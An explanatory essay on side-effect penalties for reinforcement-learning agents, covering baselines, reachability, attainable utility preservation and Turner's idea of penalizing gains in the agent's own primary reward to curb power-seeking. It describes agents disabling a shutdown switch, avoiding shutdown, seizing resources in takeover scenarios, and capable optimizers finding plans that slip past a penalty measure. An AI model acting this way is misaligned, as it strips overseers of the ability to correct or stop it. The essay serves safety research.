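# Using an agent's primary reward as a stand-in for the designer's true reward in side-effect penalties

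## Side-effect penalties and the three rewards they involve

A side-effect penalty is a term that designers subtract from the reward of a reinforcement-learning agent, a program that learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The penalty grows when the agent's actions change what remains possible in its environment. Designers use it because the reward they write for a task covers little besides the task.

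A reward that covers only one aspect of a large environment assigns no value to the rest. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the standard example. A robot earns reward for moving a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in its path. The reward doesn't depend on the vase, so if knocking it over saves even one step, the highest-scoring behaviour knocks it over. The designer can subtract reward for broken vases, but the robot could also short an electrical socket or damage the walls, and nobody can list every such item in advance.

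Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, split what the designer wants into a task part and an environment part. The task part is comparatively easy to write, since the designer built the agent with the task in mind. The environment part has to cover everything else that could go wrong, and a penalty on large changes is a coarse approximation to it. This approximation rests on the assumption that people have already arranged their rooms and factories to suit themselves, so an arbitrary change is more likely to do harm than good.

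Irreversible changes matter most, because designers expect to correct their mistakes. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) treats reward design as a game of several rounds in which the designer writes a reward, the agent optimizes it, and the designer then fixes its flaws. If a factory robot breaks an expensive machine in the first round, even a perfect reward in the second round can't undo the damage.

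### States, rewards and values

The usual model of an agent's surroundings is a Markov decision process. At each time step the environment is in some state $s$, the agent takes an action $a$, and the environment moves to a new state $s'$, which may be partly random. A reward function $R$ assigns a number $R(s,a)$ to each step. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state. A reward $k$ steps away is multiplied by $\gamma^k$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is a number below 1, so later rewards count for less.

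Two quantities do most of the work in this literature. The value $V^*_R(s)$ is the most discounted reward that an agent could expect to collect from state $s$ if it followed the best possible policy for $R$. The action value $Q^*_R(s,a)$ is the same quantity when the agent must begin with action $a$ and may behave optimally afterwards:

$$Q^*_R(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\,V^*_R(s').$$

Both are called attainable utility. The no-op ($\varnothing$), an action in which the agent does nothing for a step, has a special role.

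Suppose $\gamma = 0.9$ and the agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching a goal three moves away, which ends the episode. The reward comes with the third action, two steps after the first, so $V^*_R(s) = 0.9^2 = 0.81$. If the agent idles for one step first, the most it can get is $Q^*_R(s,\varnothing) = 0.9^3 = 0.729$. Attainable utility depends on the reward function. A step towards the goal raises it for this reward function and lowers it for one that rewards the agent for staying near its starting point.

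### The general form of the penalty

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, take the penalty apart into pieces that a designer can choose separately. At each step the agent receives

$$R(s_t,a_t) - \lambda\, d(s_{t+1}; b_{t+1}),$$

where $b$ is a baseline state used for comparison, $d$ measures how far the actual state deviates from it, and the penalty weight $\lambda$ sets how much the deviation counts against the task.

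Krakovna and colleagues use the example of a robot making an omelette to explain why a designer might penalize irreversible actions rather than forbid them. A rule that the starting state must always remain reachable would stop the robot from breaking eggs, however large the reward for breakfast. With a moderately weighted penalty, the robot would still break the eggs, because the reward for the omelette exceeds the penalty, but it would not break a vase to take a shortcut, because the gain is too small.

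If the penalty weight $\lambda$ is too small, the penalty has no effect on behaviour, and if it is too large, the agent gives up on its task. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli suggest, loosely, that $\lambda$ expresses how badly the designer thinks the reward may be misspecified. In practice, designers often start with a high $\lambda$ and lower it until the agent does something useful. Lindner and colleagues point out that this procedure can jump straight from a value at which the agent does nothing to one at which it behaves unsafely.

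The same form appears outside robotics. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), whose examples include medical treatment, scores an action by its expected outcome minus a weight times the rate of harm relative to a reference action.

### What to compare with

The simplest baseline is the starting state. It works when only the agent changes the environment. Otherwise, the agent is also penalized for changes it did not cause, so it gains by preventing them. Krakovna and colleagues show this in a small grid world set in a sushi restaurant. A dish of sushi travels along a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer while the agent tries to reach a goal square. The agent can get there in the same number of steps with or without touching the dish. Once the customer eats the sushi, every state that contains it becomes unreachable. An agent penalized when states become unreachable therefore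 does better by taking the dish off the belt, which Krakovna and colleagues call interference.

A second candidate is the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing since the beginning. The customer eats the sushi in that history too, so the agent is no longer penalized for the meal. But suppose the belt carries a vase that will smash if it reaches the end, and the agent is rewarded for lifting it off. The vase breaks in the history where the agent does nothing, so the agent is penalized at every later step for the vase being intact. It can end the penalty by collecting its reward and then returning the vase to the belt, which is called offsetting.

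Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli avoided offsetting by restarting the baseline at every step. Their penalty compares the result of the agent's latest action with the result of a single no-op from the same previous state. The agent is penalized for rescuing the vase only once, when it does so, and a no-op is never penalized.

This stepwise baseline misses delayed effects. If the agent drops a vase from a high-rise, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it lands the breakage is part of the baseline. The usual fix is to simulate several further steps of inaction after both the action and the no-op, then compare the resulting states. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes a case that this fix doesn't handle. An agent on its way to the shop opens the front door, and if the door stays open the wind will knock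 over a vase inside. The simulation correctly penalizes the agent for the vase when it opens the door. After that, the broken vase is the default outcome, so the agent has no incentive to close the door because doing so wouldn't reduce the penalty it has already received.

They concluded that the comparison should run from the start of the episode after all, and that the agent should keep receiving reward for a completed task so that it has no motive to undo the task. Lindner and colleagues object that an agent that keeps receiving reward after it finishes has an incentive to avoid shutdown. They consider offsetting an unsolved problem because the agent should close the door but should not put the vase back, and no existing baseline distinguishes these cases.

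Researchers also disagree about what the baseline is for. Lindner and colleagues say it should represent a safe policy, and they note that a car on a highway would crash if the agent did nothing. Krakovna and colleagues argue in the 2020 paper that it should represent only what happens by default, because bad outcomes that the agent did not cause are not its side effects. That reading works well for the sushi restaurant but poorly for a driver. As their 2018 paper shows, if inaction would wreck the car at every moment, the agent gets no penalty for spilling coffee on the seats. Krakovna said on the podcast AXRP that toy environments usually have a well-defined no-op but the real world does not.

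### What to measure

Early proposals measured the distance between states directly. Amodei and colleagues warned that this distance depends heavily on how one represents the state. For example, one could represent a spinning fan as a constant feature of the room or as a constant source of change. Later work mostly measures what the agent can still bring about.

The basic quantity is reachability, $\rho(x;y)$, which is the expected value of $\gamma^{N}$, where $N$ is the number of steps the agent needs to get from state $x$ to state $y$ by the best route. It equals 1 if the agent is already there and 0 if it can never arrive. One could penalize $1 - \rho(s_t;b_t)$, the difficulty of getting back to the baseline, but any irreversible action maximizes this penalty, so breaking one vase is penalized as much as breaking a hundred. In another of the grid worlds of Krakovna and colleagues, a box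 blocks the agent's way, and the agent cannot restore the original layout after pushing it in any direction. Pushing the box into a corner, where it is stuck permanently, is therefore penalized no more than pushing it to the side.

Relative reachability, their remedy, looks at all states in place of the baseline alone:

$$d_{RR}(s_t;b_t) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal S|}\sum_{x \in \mathcal S}\max\big(\rho(b_t;x)-\rho(s_t;x),\,0\big).$$

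This is the average loss of reachability over all states in $\mathcal S$. Suppose a world has ten states, six of which have the vase intact, and there is no discounting. From the baseline, the agent can reach all ten. After it breaks the vase, it can reach only four, so the deviation is 6/10. With discounting, breaking a vase that the agent could mend would still produce some deviation, because mending takes time and the intact states are therefore further away.

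Attainable utility generalizes this from states to goals. The designer supplies a set of $n$ auxiliary reward functions $R_1,\dots,R_n$, which have no use outside the penalty, and measures how much the agent's prospects change for each:

$$d_{AU}(s_t;b_t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big|V^*_{R_i}(b_t)-V^*_{R_i}(s_t)\big|.$$

If each state has its own auxiliary reward, equal to 1 on arrival in that state and 0 otherwise, the values in this formula are essentially the reachabilities. The practical difference is in how much must be computed. Exact relative reachability needs a figure for every pair of states, whereas attainable utility needs one learned value function per auxiliary reward. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) used only one auxiliary reward.

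The two formulas also differ in that relative reachability penalizes only losses, while attainable utility penalizes gains as well. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli penalize gains with shutdown in mind. If the designers are about to switch the agent off and it does nothing, its prospects for nearly every goal fall to zero, but if it disables the switch, they stay high. Disabling the switch is therefore a gain relative to inaction, so a penalty on losses alone is zero and a penalty on all changes is large, provided the comparison extends far enough ahead to include the shutdown. Krakovna and colleagues accept this point but note that penalizing gains also makes it harder for the agent to bring about changes that people would welcome.

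### Attainable utility preservation

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) puts these choices together: auxiliary rewards, a one-step no-op baseline, and a charge for changes in either direction. Turner, on AXRP (2021), described it as starting from a partial goal, such as crossing the room, and subtracting the amount by which the agent changes its ability to reach a range of other goals. In symbols, the agent optimizes

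$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\sum_i \big|Q^*_{R_i}(s,a) - Q^*_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)\big|}{\sum_i Q^*_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)}.$$

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) still uses almost the same definition and repeats the warning that the designer may have misspecified $R$.

Suppose there is a single auxiliary reward and $\lambda = 2$. An action leaves the agent with $Q_{\text{aux}}(s,a) = 6$, while doing nothing would leave it with $Q_{\text{aux}}(s,\varnothing) = 8$. The penalty is $2 \times |6 - 8|/8 = 0.5$, so if the action earns 1 unit of task reward, the agent nets 0.5. An action that raised the auxiliary value from 8 to 10 would receive the same penalty. An action that ended the episode would reduce the auxiliary value to 0, for a penalty of $2 \times 8/8 = 2$, which equals $\lambda$. If finishing the task earned a reward of 1 but also ended the episode,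 the agent would net $-1$ and would do better not to finish.

The penalty has a denominator because the units of a reward function are arbitrary. Multiplying the auxiliary reward by ten raises the values to 60 and 80 but leaves the penalty at 0.5. Adding a constant, however, changes the penalty. With $\gamma = 0.9$, an extra 0.8 of auxiliary reward per step, forever, adds 8 to both values, making them 14 and 16. The penalty halves to 0.25, although the agent's best behaviour under the auxiliary reward is unchanged. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli offer an alternative denominator, the penalty of some mild action, with which constants cancel too. Dividing by $Q_{\text{aux}}(s,\varnothing)$ also requires positive auxiliary rewards, since otherwise the denominator could be zero or negative.

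### Which reward belongs in the penalty

Side-effect penalties involve three rewards. The primary reward $R$ is the function the designer wrote and the agent tries to maximize, and it may be incomplete or wrong. The true reward would express everything the designer wants. An auxiliary reward appears only in the penalty, where it is used to measure how the agent's actions change its ability to earn that reward.

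The grid-world experiments of Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli use all three rewards. In most of them, the agent's primary reward is 1 for reaching a goal square. The experimenters also keep a score, hidden from the agent, that subtracts 2 if the agent causes a side effect such as bumping into a person. This score serves as the true reward, and they can write it down only because the world is tiny and they designed its one hazard. The auxiliary rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, one for each state, and are unrelated to people or goal squares.

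Outside such a world, the designer has no usable form of the hidden score. If one existed, the agent could maximize it directly and the penalty would have no purpose. The true reward would also be the ideal auxiliary reward, since the penalty is meant to keep the agent able to satisfy it once the designer has corrected $R$. Because the true reward is unavailable, the penalty needs a substitute. Lindner and colleagues observe that a designer who tries to build the substitute by hand, with value functions that mark some side effects as worse than others, can make the same specification errors as before.

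Researchers have proposed three substitutes for the true reward. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli draw many auxiliary rewards at random, reasoning that an action that ruins the agent's prospects for the true reward will usually disturb its prospects for many other rewards. In 2020, Turner proposed using the primary reward $R$ itself, reasoning that an agent optimizing $R$ gains power (the ability to achieve a wide range of goals) because power lets it collect more of $R$. Others model what people want. *Be Considerate* (2021) adjusts the agent's reward with a probability distribution over the value functions of other agents that may act in the environment, as a proxy for their welfare and continued ability to act.

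## The case for sampling many goals

Random auxiliary rewards are meant only to keep the agent able to satisfy the true reward later, once the designer has corrected the primary reward. Actions that destroy this ability also tend to make many other goals harder to achieve. A designer who penalizes actions that affect the agent's ability to achieve many goals will therefore probably protect its ability to satisfy the true reward, without knowing what that reward is.

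### Correcting the reward after mistakes

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli place this argument in the repeated game of reward correction described above. They judge the agent by its regret, the gap between the true reward it could have collected over all rounds and what it did collect. A reversible mistake, such as painting a batch of vases the wrong colour, adds to regret only until the next correction, but a broken machine adds to it in every later round.

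One argument for sampling many goals is that irreversible mistakes rarely affect just one. Spilled paint gets in the way of every goal that involves a clean floor, and a broken machine rules out everything it could have produced. Goals also compete for the same time and body, so someone who goes hiking can't get to the airport as quickly. If this holds generally, the optimal value functions of very different reward functions are correlated, and an agent that preserves its prospects for some of them usually preserves the rest.

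They therefore do not assume that the correct reward belongs to the auxiliary set. If value functions were uncorrelated, they reason, a designer drawing random rewards like those in their grid worlds would need an enormous number of draws to find one that resembled an instruction to avoid side effects, but five were enough.

A small calculation suggests why. In the ten-state world from the relative reachability example above, breaking the vase leaves only four states reachable. Suppose the agent can stay in any state it reaches and is patient enough that only its long-run reward per step matters. Its attainable utility is then the highest reward among the reachable states. For a randomly drawn reward function, breaking the vase lowers this with probability 0.6, the chance that the best of the ten states is one of the six that become unreachable. With five independent draws, the chance that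 attainable utility falls for none of them is $0.4^5$, or about 1%, even if none of the five resembles a reward for intact vases.

Turner said on AXRP that when he wrote the 2019 paper, he had no formal explanation of why random goals should track anything people care about. He had intuitions, such as that an agent that dies can't achieve either of two goals, while one that becomes faster can probably achieve both more easily. In his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), he still describes the link between random goals and the correct one as a hope. Two later formal models make the assumptions behind that hope easier to see.

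### Preparing for an unknown next task

Krakovna and colleagues (2020) treat the agent's current task as the first of two. The agent doesn't know the second task, and nobody resets the environment in between. If the agent breaks a vase during the first task, it can't put flowers in that vase during the second. The designer therefore defines the tasks that might come next instead of defining side effects.

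They define those tasks very simply. Each possible future task $i$ has one goal state $g_i$, and the agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching it. From state $s$, the task is worth the reachability of $g_i$, written here as $\mathbb{E}[\gamma^{N_i(s)}]$. Every state in the environment is equally likely to be the goal, so the probability of task $i$ is $F(i)=1/|\mathcal S|$. They also interpret the discount factor as the probability that the current task continues for another step. While it continues, the agent receives an extra reward

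$$r_{\text{aux}}(s)=\beta\,(1-\gamma)\sum_i F(i)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{N_i(s)}\big].$$

When the current task reaches its final state, the factor $1-\gamma$ becomes 1 because the next task is then certain to begin. $\beta$ controls the importance of the future task and is set to the largest value that still lets the agent finish the current one.

Krakovna and colleagues argue that single-state goals can represent what a designer might want next, though they may look too crude, because complicated tasks often break down into simple ones. For example, if an agent avoids breaking either of two vases, it can also perform a task that needs both.

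The extra reward brings back the interference problem of the sushi restaurant, as they demonstrate in a world with two states. Call them "food on the plate" and "food eaten". The food gets eaten at the next step unless the agent prevents it, and nothing brings it back. While the food is on the plate, the agent can satisfy a future task that wants it there at once, and a task that wants it eaten one step later. The sum in the formula is then $F(\text{plate})+\gamma F(\text{eaten})$. After the meal it is only $F(\text{eaten})$. The agent therefore gains by guarding the plate whenever

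$$F(\text{plate}) > (1-\gamma)\,F(\text{eaten}).$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, the agent leaves the diner alone only if the next task is at least ten times as likely to require the food to be eaten. A uniform distribution falls far short of that ratio.

The remedy compares the agent with an imaginary reference agent that has followed a baseline policy, such as doing nothing, since the start of the episode. When the future task begins, both agents head for the goal state, and the real agent receives its reward only once both have arrived. In a deterministic environment, if the real agent needs $n$ steps and the reference agent needs $n'$, the task is worth $\gamma^{\max(n,n')}$. Once the diner has eaten in the reference history, $n'$ is infinite for any task that needs the food, so the real agent gains nothing by keeping the food from the diner. If the vase is intact in the reference history but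 the real agent has broken it, $n$ is infinite for any task that needs the vase, and the agent loses that reward.

Krakovna and colleagues prove that in deterministic environments the filtered reward removes every incentive to interfere, because $\gamma^{\max(n,n')}$ never exceeds $\gamma^{n'}$, which is what the agent would get by following the baseline. In these environments, the filtered reward also creates the same incentives as the relative reachability penalty.

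The proof doesn't extend to environments with chance events. Suppose a person walks into the room and knocks over the vase 10% of the time. The agent should not interfere when that happens, and it should not break the vase the other 90% of the time. An average over both possibilities can't separate these cases. The comparison has to use the same chance outcomes in both histories, which a programmer can arrange in a simulator by fixing the random seed. Krakovna and colleagues don't know how to do this elsewhere.

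### Acting before the true reward arrives

*Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022) models the designer's problem as a game between a human and an assistant. The human knows the true reward function, while the assistant knows only a probability distribution $\mathcal D$ over possible reward functions. At a random time $t$, the human announces the true reward function in full. Until then, the assistant gets no hints about it, and nothing the assistant does affects when the announcement comes. The assistant is in a similar position to restaurant staff who don't know what their first customer will order, so they should prepare for a range of orders.

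After the announcement, the assistant follows the best policy for the reward it has heard. The difficulty is how to act beforehand. Let $\bar R$ be the average of all the reward functions in $\mathcal D$, weighted by their probabilities. A policy for the waiting period earns an expected total of

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=0}^{t-1}\gamma^i \bar R(s_i)\;+\;\gamma^t\,\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal D}\,V^*_R(s_t)\right].$$

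The sum covers the waiting period, when the assistant has no evidence about which reward is true. Its path therefore can't depend on the true reward, and only the average reward matters. The remaining term is the assistant's attainable utility at the moment of the announcement, averaged over the rewards the human might announce. Turner's formal measure of power is this average, rescaled and with the current state's reward removed.

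If the announcement is infinitely far away, the best the assistant can do is maximize $\bar R$. If $\bar R$ is the same in every state, only the attainable-utility term matters, and the assistant should just keep its options open.

The problem becomes much easier if the announcement has the same probability $p$ of arriving at each step. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli recommend this assumption for a designer who knows only the average waiting time: an average of ten steps gives $p=0.1$. The time already spent waiting then carries no information about the time left, so the assistant can decide on the basis of the current state alone. It acts optimally if it maximizes the ordinary reward

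$$R'(s)=(1-p)\,\bar R(s)+p\,\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal D}\,V^*_R(s)$$

with the discount factor $(1-p)\gamma$. The future-task reward of Krakovna and colleagues, before they add the baseline, is approximately the special case in which $\mathcal D$ gives equal probability to every single-state goal.

They also rewrite this solution so that it looks like a side-effect penalty:

$$\bar R(s_i)-\frac{p}{1-p}\,\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal D}\Big[V^*_R(s_i^{\varnothing})-V^*_R(s_i)\Big].$$

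Here $s_i^{\varnothing}$ is the state the environment would have reached after $i$ steps of inaction, averaged over any chance events. In AUP, the primary reward $R$ stands in for $\bar R$, and the penalty weight $\lambda$ roughly corresponds to $p/(1-p)$. This multiplier is 1/9 when $p=0.1$ and 1 when $p=0.5$. An assistant that expects an early correction should care more about its options because it will spend more time pursuing the corrected reward.

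The game only partly matches AUP, which penalizes gains in attainable utility as well as losses, whereas the assistant in the game benefits from gains. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli warn that a real agent seeking to increase its own power might stop people from correcting it. This can't happen in their game, because the assistant can't influence when the announcement comes. They also say they have not derived AUP, or any other existing penalty, as a solution to the game. So the game supports the general strategy of keeping many goals achievable while the true one is unknown, but it doesn't show that the AUP formula is the right way to do this.

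### When a random goal tracks the designer's goal

The argument is most convincing for damage that affects nearly everything the agent could do. An agent that can no longer move will do worse at almost any goal, including absurd ones. Turner told AXRP that he wrote a later paper on power-seeking partly to find out why AUP worked. Its result is roughly that when an agent must choose between two separate sets of final outcomes, the larger set contains the best outcome for more goals. An action that closes off most outcomes therefore harms most goals. However, a designer has one particular goal, which is safe if it behaves like a typical sampled goal.

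In a large world, averaging over random rewards may produce too small a penalty for breaking the vase. In the ten-state calculation, the average attainable utility before the breakage is 10/11, since the highest of $n$ random numbers between 0 and 1 averages $n/(n+1)$. Afterwards it is 4/5, a loss of 0.11. If there are 1,000 states and breaking the vase again removes 60% of them, the average falls from 1000/1001 to 400/401, a loss of about 0.0015. Under nearly every random reward, some remaining state is almost as good as the best one lost, but a person who wants the vase has no such replacement. The designer could raise $\lambda$ to compensate, but this would also increase every other penalty.

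Single-state goals don't have this weakness. If all states are equally likely to be the goal, breaking the vase eliminates 60% of future tasks in both worlds. A uniform draw over goal states and a uniform draw of rewards for every state assign very different penalties to the same accident, even though both seem neutral.

Direct evidence on unseen random goals is mixed. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli scored an AUP agent on 1,000 new random rewards. It beat an ordinary agent on 78% of them in one grid world but only 49% in another, and the researchers could not explain the difference.

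Goals that depend on features nobody cares about cause a different problem, because the penalty is an average. With ten auxiliary goals on the same scale, one might depend on a vase and the other nine on the pattern of dust on the floor. Breaking the vase destroys all of the agent's prospects for one goal, so the average loss is 0.1. Walking through the dust destroys half of its prospects for nine goals, so the average loss is 0.45. The agent would rather break the vase than cross the floor. Changing $\lambda$ doesn't help, since it multiplies both losses by the same factor.

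Even a sensible list of objects leaves some decisions open. Suppose two identical jars stand in the agent's way, and one belonged to the owner's grandmother. Breaking either jar removes the same options, so a distribution over goals that contains no information about the owner penalizes both equally. A defender of random goals can reply that the penalty doesn't need to rank the jars, because the agent can walk around both and let the designer say later what each is worth. This works as long as the agent can avoid both jars. Turner conceded on AXRP that side-effect methods will have a lot of trouble when an agent must quickly make an irreversible choice that depends on the true goal.

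### How much the distribution already contains

One objection is that any distribution good enough to avoid these failures already contains information about human values. Such information can easily enter through the way the designer describes states. In the earlier ten-state world, the vase is intact in six states and broken in four. If the description also records how the shards lie, so that each broken state becomes 24 different states, the world has 102 states. Breaking the vase still puts six of them out of reach, but if every state is equally likely to be the goal, the loss falls from 60% of future tasks to about 6%, only because the designer now counts each arrangement of shards as a separate state.

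Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, raised a similar objection with Turner. A room full of air can be described by its temperature and pressure, or by the exact position of every molecule. People would recognize a side effect described in terms of temperature, but rewards drawn at random over molecular positions would mostly depend on differences that nobody could notice or want.

Turner answered that the auxiliary goals should be of the same type as a partly useful objective, which would divide the world into objects and features. He expected the primary reward's own format to generally work. He pointed to his later experiments in larger environments, where the auxiliary reward came from a program that had learned to compress the agent's observations rather than from a random number for every state. Filan asked whether this meant the designer must supply the kinds of variables that matter to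 people. Turner agreed, at least for modest uses such as keeping a robot from breaking things.

A designer can tell an agent that rooms contain vases and floors without giving a full account of human values, such as how much a vase is worth or whether anyone wants it moved. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli suggest going a little further and first training an agent to handle vases, to clean, and to make widgets. The value functions it learns for these tasks would serve as auxiliary rewards for a more ambitious job. The agent would receive penalties for anything that affected vases, cleanliness or the widget equipment, so the designer would not have to list each possible accident.

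The delayed-specification game makes the objection harder to answer, because the same distribution $\mathcal D$ determines both how the assistant should act now and which options it should preserve. If every state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, the average reward $\bar R$ is 0.5 everywhere, so an assistant that solves the game for this distribution ignores the designer's task and only keeps its options open. AUP avoids this by taking the task from the primary reward and the options to preserve from a separate random draw, but this combination doesn't correspond to a single coherent belief about what the designer wants.

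The game also gives the assistant no reason to leave the diner's food alone. The penalty form of its solution includes a comparison with inaction, but the assistant can't influence the attainable utility under inaction, so subtracting it changes the score without changing any decision. If all goal states are equally likely, the assistant still guards the plate. It stops only if $\mathcal D$ reflects that diners want to eat, or if the designer adds a filter like that of Krakovna and colleagues, which itself depends on a judgement about what the agent should leave alone.

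Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli acknowledge that $\mathcal D$ is hard to specify in practice. They think existing side-effect penalties produce behaviour that is reasonably insensitive to the choice of $\mathcal D$, and they leave explaining this theoretically to later work. In one encouraging test, an AUP agent with random auxiliary rewards stayed nearly as able as an ordinary agent to pursue the exact negative of the true reward. Krakovna and colleagues suggest instead that designers might learn the distribution of future tasks from human feedback, which would make the use of people's preferences explicit.

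The claim that a designer can protect the true reward without knowing anything about it is therefore strongest for damage that ruins almost every goal. To protect a particular vase, the designer needs a distribution of goals that depend on what happens to vases. The primary reward is one source of information about what the goals should depend on, and the game already relies on it by equating $R$ with the average $\bar R$. The simplest distribution with that average is the primary reward plus independent random noise in each state, which produces variations on the task the designer wrote.

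## The case for using the agent's own primary reward

In February 2020 Turner proposed putting the primary reward $R$ into the penalty, for a reason that doesn't depend on how well $R$ describes what the designer wants. He was considering agents far more capable than people. Such an agent can work out that breaking vases would get it into trouble, so it leaves them alone as long as people hold power over it. Turner worried that the agent would take that power from them. His test case was an agent that puts a strawberry on a plate without taking over the world, and he wanted to use $R$ to measure how much power the agent gained along the way.

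### From catastrophe to power

In Turner's account, an event has an impact on people if it changes their ability to get what they want, and it is a catastrophe for them if it destroys that ability. Some events are catastrophes only for agents with a particular goal. For example, the first tied shoe is a catastrophe for an agent that values only universes in which nobody has ever tied a shoe. Other events, such as an asteroid strike, are catastrophes for nearly every agent.

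He argues that most human catastrophes resemble the asteroid. People value many things, and that value roughly adds up across places and times, so a loss in one place doesn't stop them from making something good in another. As long as they keep energy, time and control over their future, their long-run prospects stay reasonably high.

A competitor can take that control away without malice. Most goals are easier to reach with more resources, and most give an agent no reason to leave resources for others. Turner imagines two agents with identical reward functions, each earning reward for drinking coffee. They compete because each wants the coffee for itself.

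Turner uses these premises to formulate the catastrophic convergence conjecture, which holds that the best policy for an unaligned goal is usually catastrophic because the agent has an incentive to seek power. A goal counts as aligned if every policy that stays optimal for it as the agent cares more about the future does what people want. The conjecture covers agents that optimize a reward in the real world or another rich multi-agent setting. It does not cover a perfect tic-tac-toe player, which is no threat even though its reward ignores human welfare. Turner also sets aside the wider harms that could follow when many developers deploy such agents.

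The conjecture describes a tendency, and Turner lists several exceptions. A reward that the agent maximizes by doing nothing is unaligned but harmless. A reward for hurting people leads to catastrophe even if the agent does not seek power. An AI system could also mismanage an electrical grid and set off a nuclear war. Turner claims that when a catastrophic policy is optimal, it is usually because power helps the agent reach its goal.

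The conjecture is closely related to the argument that agents with a wide variety of goals will seek power and thereby disempower humanity. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad calls this the argument from power-seeking and disputes the theorems that researchers have offered to support it, including one by Turner and colleagues. Turner gave the conjecture a 70% chance of being true.

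The next step takes the contrapositive of the conjecture. If catastrophe implies power-seeking, then an agent that doesn't seek power doesn't cause a catastrophe. This step requires the claim that when a goal isn't malicious and its optimal policy is catastrophic, power-seeking is the cause. The conjecture as Turner words it is slightly different, and is mostly about how many unaligned goals end badly. But he has confirmed that he intends this logic, though not as an absolute rule.

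Preventing power gain also doesn't guarantee safety, because catastrophic policies only tend to seek power, rather than always doing so. Suppose that 80 of 100 unaligned goals have catastrophic optimal policies, and that 76 of those policies seek power while none of the harmless ones do. Preventing power gain would then remove most of the danger, since power-seeking policies account for 95% of the catastrophes. But of the 24 goals whose optimal policies don't seek power, 4 would still end in catastrophe, or one in six.

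### What the penalty is meant to allow

Turner separates the idea from any formula for it. The idea is an instruction of the form "make paperclips, but don't gain power". An agent that followed it would not copy itself or build many factories, but it would still act, because it earns reward for paperclips. He expects it to find narrow improvements in how it makes them.

Suppose an agent that makes paperclips has three possible plans. It could make ten a day. It could make ten a day while also taking over the planet and acquiring a conglomerate that could produce millions but never does. Or it could take over the planet and produce the millions. The first two plans have the same output, so any limit on output that allows one also allows the other. They differ in how many paperclips the agent *could* make, which is what attainable utility measures.

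Turner sees a practical advantage in measuring the agent's abilities rather than its effects. Unlike a penalty on physical change, a penalty on power doesn't require a list of the changes that count, or a way to decide whether the agent is responsible for a tornado that followed from its turning left. Rearranging stars that nobody can reach, for example, is an enormous physical change, but it gives the agent almost no new ability.

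Turner also expects designers to keep a kind of indirect control. If the agent hasn't gained power over them, they can still switch it off when they dislike what it is starting to do. The same restraint applies to agents with good intentions, though. He concedes that a designer couldn't ask such an agent to secure the world's future single-handedly, since that takes power.

### Why the primary reward measures power

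An agent that optimizes $R$ gains power to get more of $R$. Turner therefore proposes penalizing the agent whenever it becomes more able to obtain $R$, which removes its motive for gaining power.

This argument does not require $R$ to be an estimate of human values. A reward for paperclips is a very poor summary of what people care about. But if an agent with that reward takes control of the world's steel, it can make far more paperclips, so $V^*_R$ rises even though $R$ contains nothing about who used to own the steel.

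The sampled-goals penalty depends on a correlation between random goals and the designer's goal. The own-reward penalty instead depends on two assumptions, that a small gain in attainable $R$ means a small gain in power, and that a small gain in power leaves people able to pursue what they want. Turner considers the first close to automatic for an agent that seeks power only for the sake of $R$, and the second comes from the conjecture. Critics dispute both.

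The own-reward penalty is not meant to detect ordinary side effects. If $R$ doesn't depend on a vase and the broken pieces don't get in the way, breaking it leaves $V^*_R$ unchanged and incurs no penalty. Turner accepted that this makes the penalty unsuitable for small worlds full of fragile objects. He argued that people in those worlds can act only through the agent, so the agent has to preserve a wide range of its own options to preserve theirs. In the real world, people can act for themselves as long as nothing has taken control from them.

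The reasoning also assumes that the agent pursues $R$. Turner's 2020 argument relies throughout on the assumption that a reward function specifies a trained agent's goal. He has since rejected that assumption and now describes reward as a signal that shapes the agent during training. If training on $R$ produces an agent with some other goal, that agent may gain power that adds little to its ability to obtain $R$, and measuring power with $R$ would miss that gain.

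### Why a fixed auxiliary reward was not enough

*Attainable Utility Preservation* describes the version Turner set out to revise, which keeps the auxiliary reward separate from the primary one. For a very capable agent, he first considered an auxiliary reward of 1 whenever the agent is switched on and 0 otherwise. Almost any way of gaining power also helps an agent stay switched on, so this reward seems to measure power well. Turner thought that if the penalty compared outcomes after a week of waiting instead of a single step, it would catch all the classic catastrophe scenarios without requiring the designer to supply any information about human values.

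His objection concerns strong optimization. The agent searches for plans that score well on $R$ and have little effect on the auxiliary measure. Ability to survive and ability to obtain $R$ usually rise together, but a capable agent may find unusual plans that increase its ability to obtain $R$ without changing its ability to survive. Suppose a plan raises attainable $R$ from 10 to 1,000 while attainable survival stays at 8. The penalty is $\lambda \times |8-8|/8 = 0$, whatever the value of $\lambda$. Turner thought random auxiliary rewards had the same weakness when the agent was capable enough.

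Using $R$ itself closes this gap, because the agent can't become more able to obtain $R$ without becoming more able to obtain $R$.

### Four versions of the formula

Turner numbered his formulas, starting with the ordinary AUP reward as equation 1. Equation 2 replaces the auxiliary reward with the primary one:

$$R(s,a)-\lambda\,\frac{\big|Q^*_R(s,a)-Q^*_R(s,\varnothing)\big|}{Q^*_R(s,\varnothing)}. \tag{2}$$

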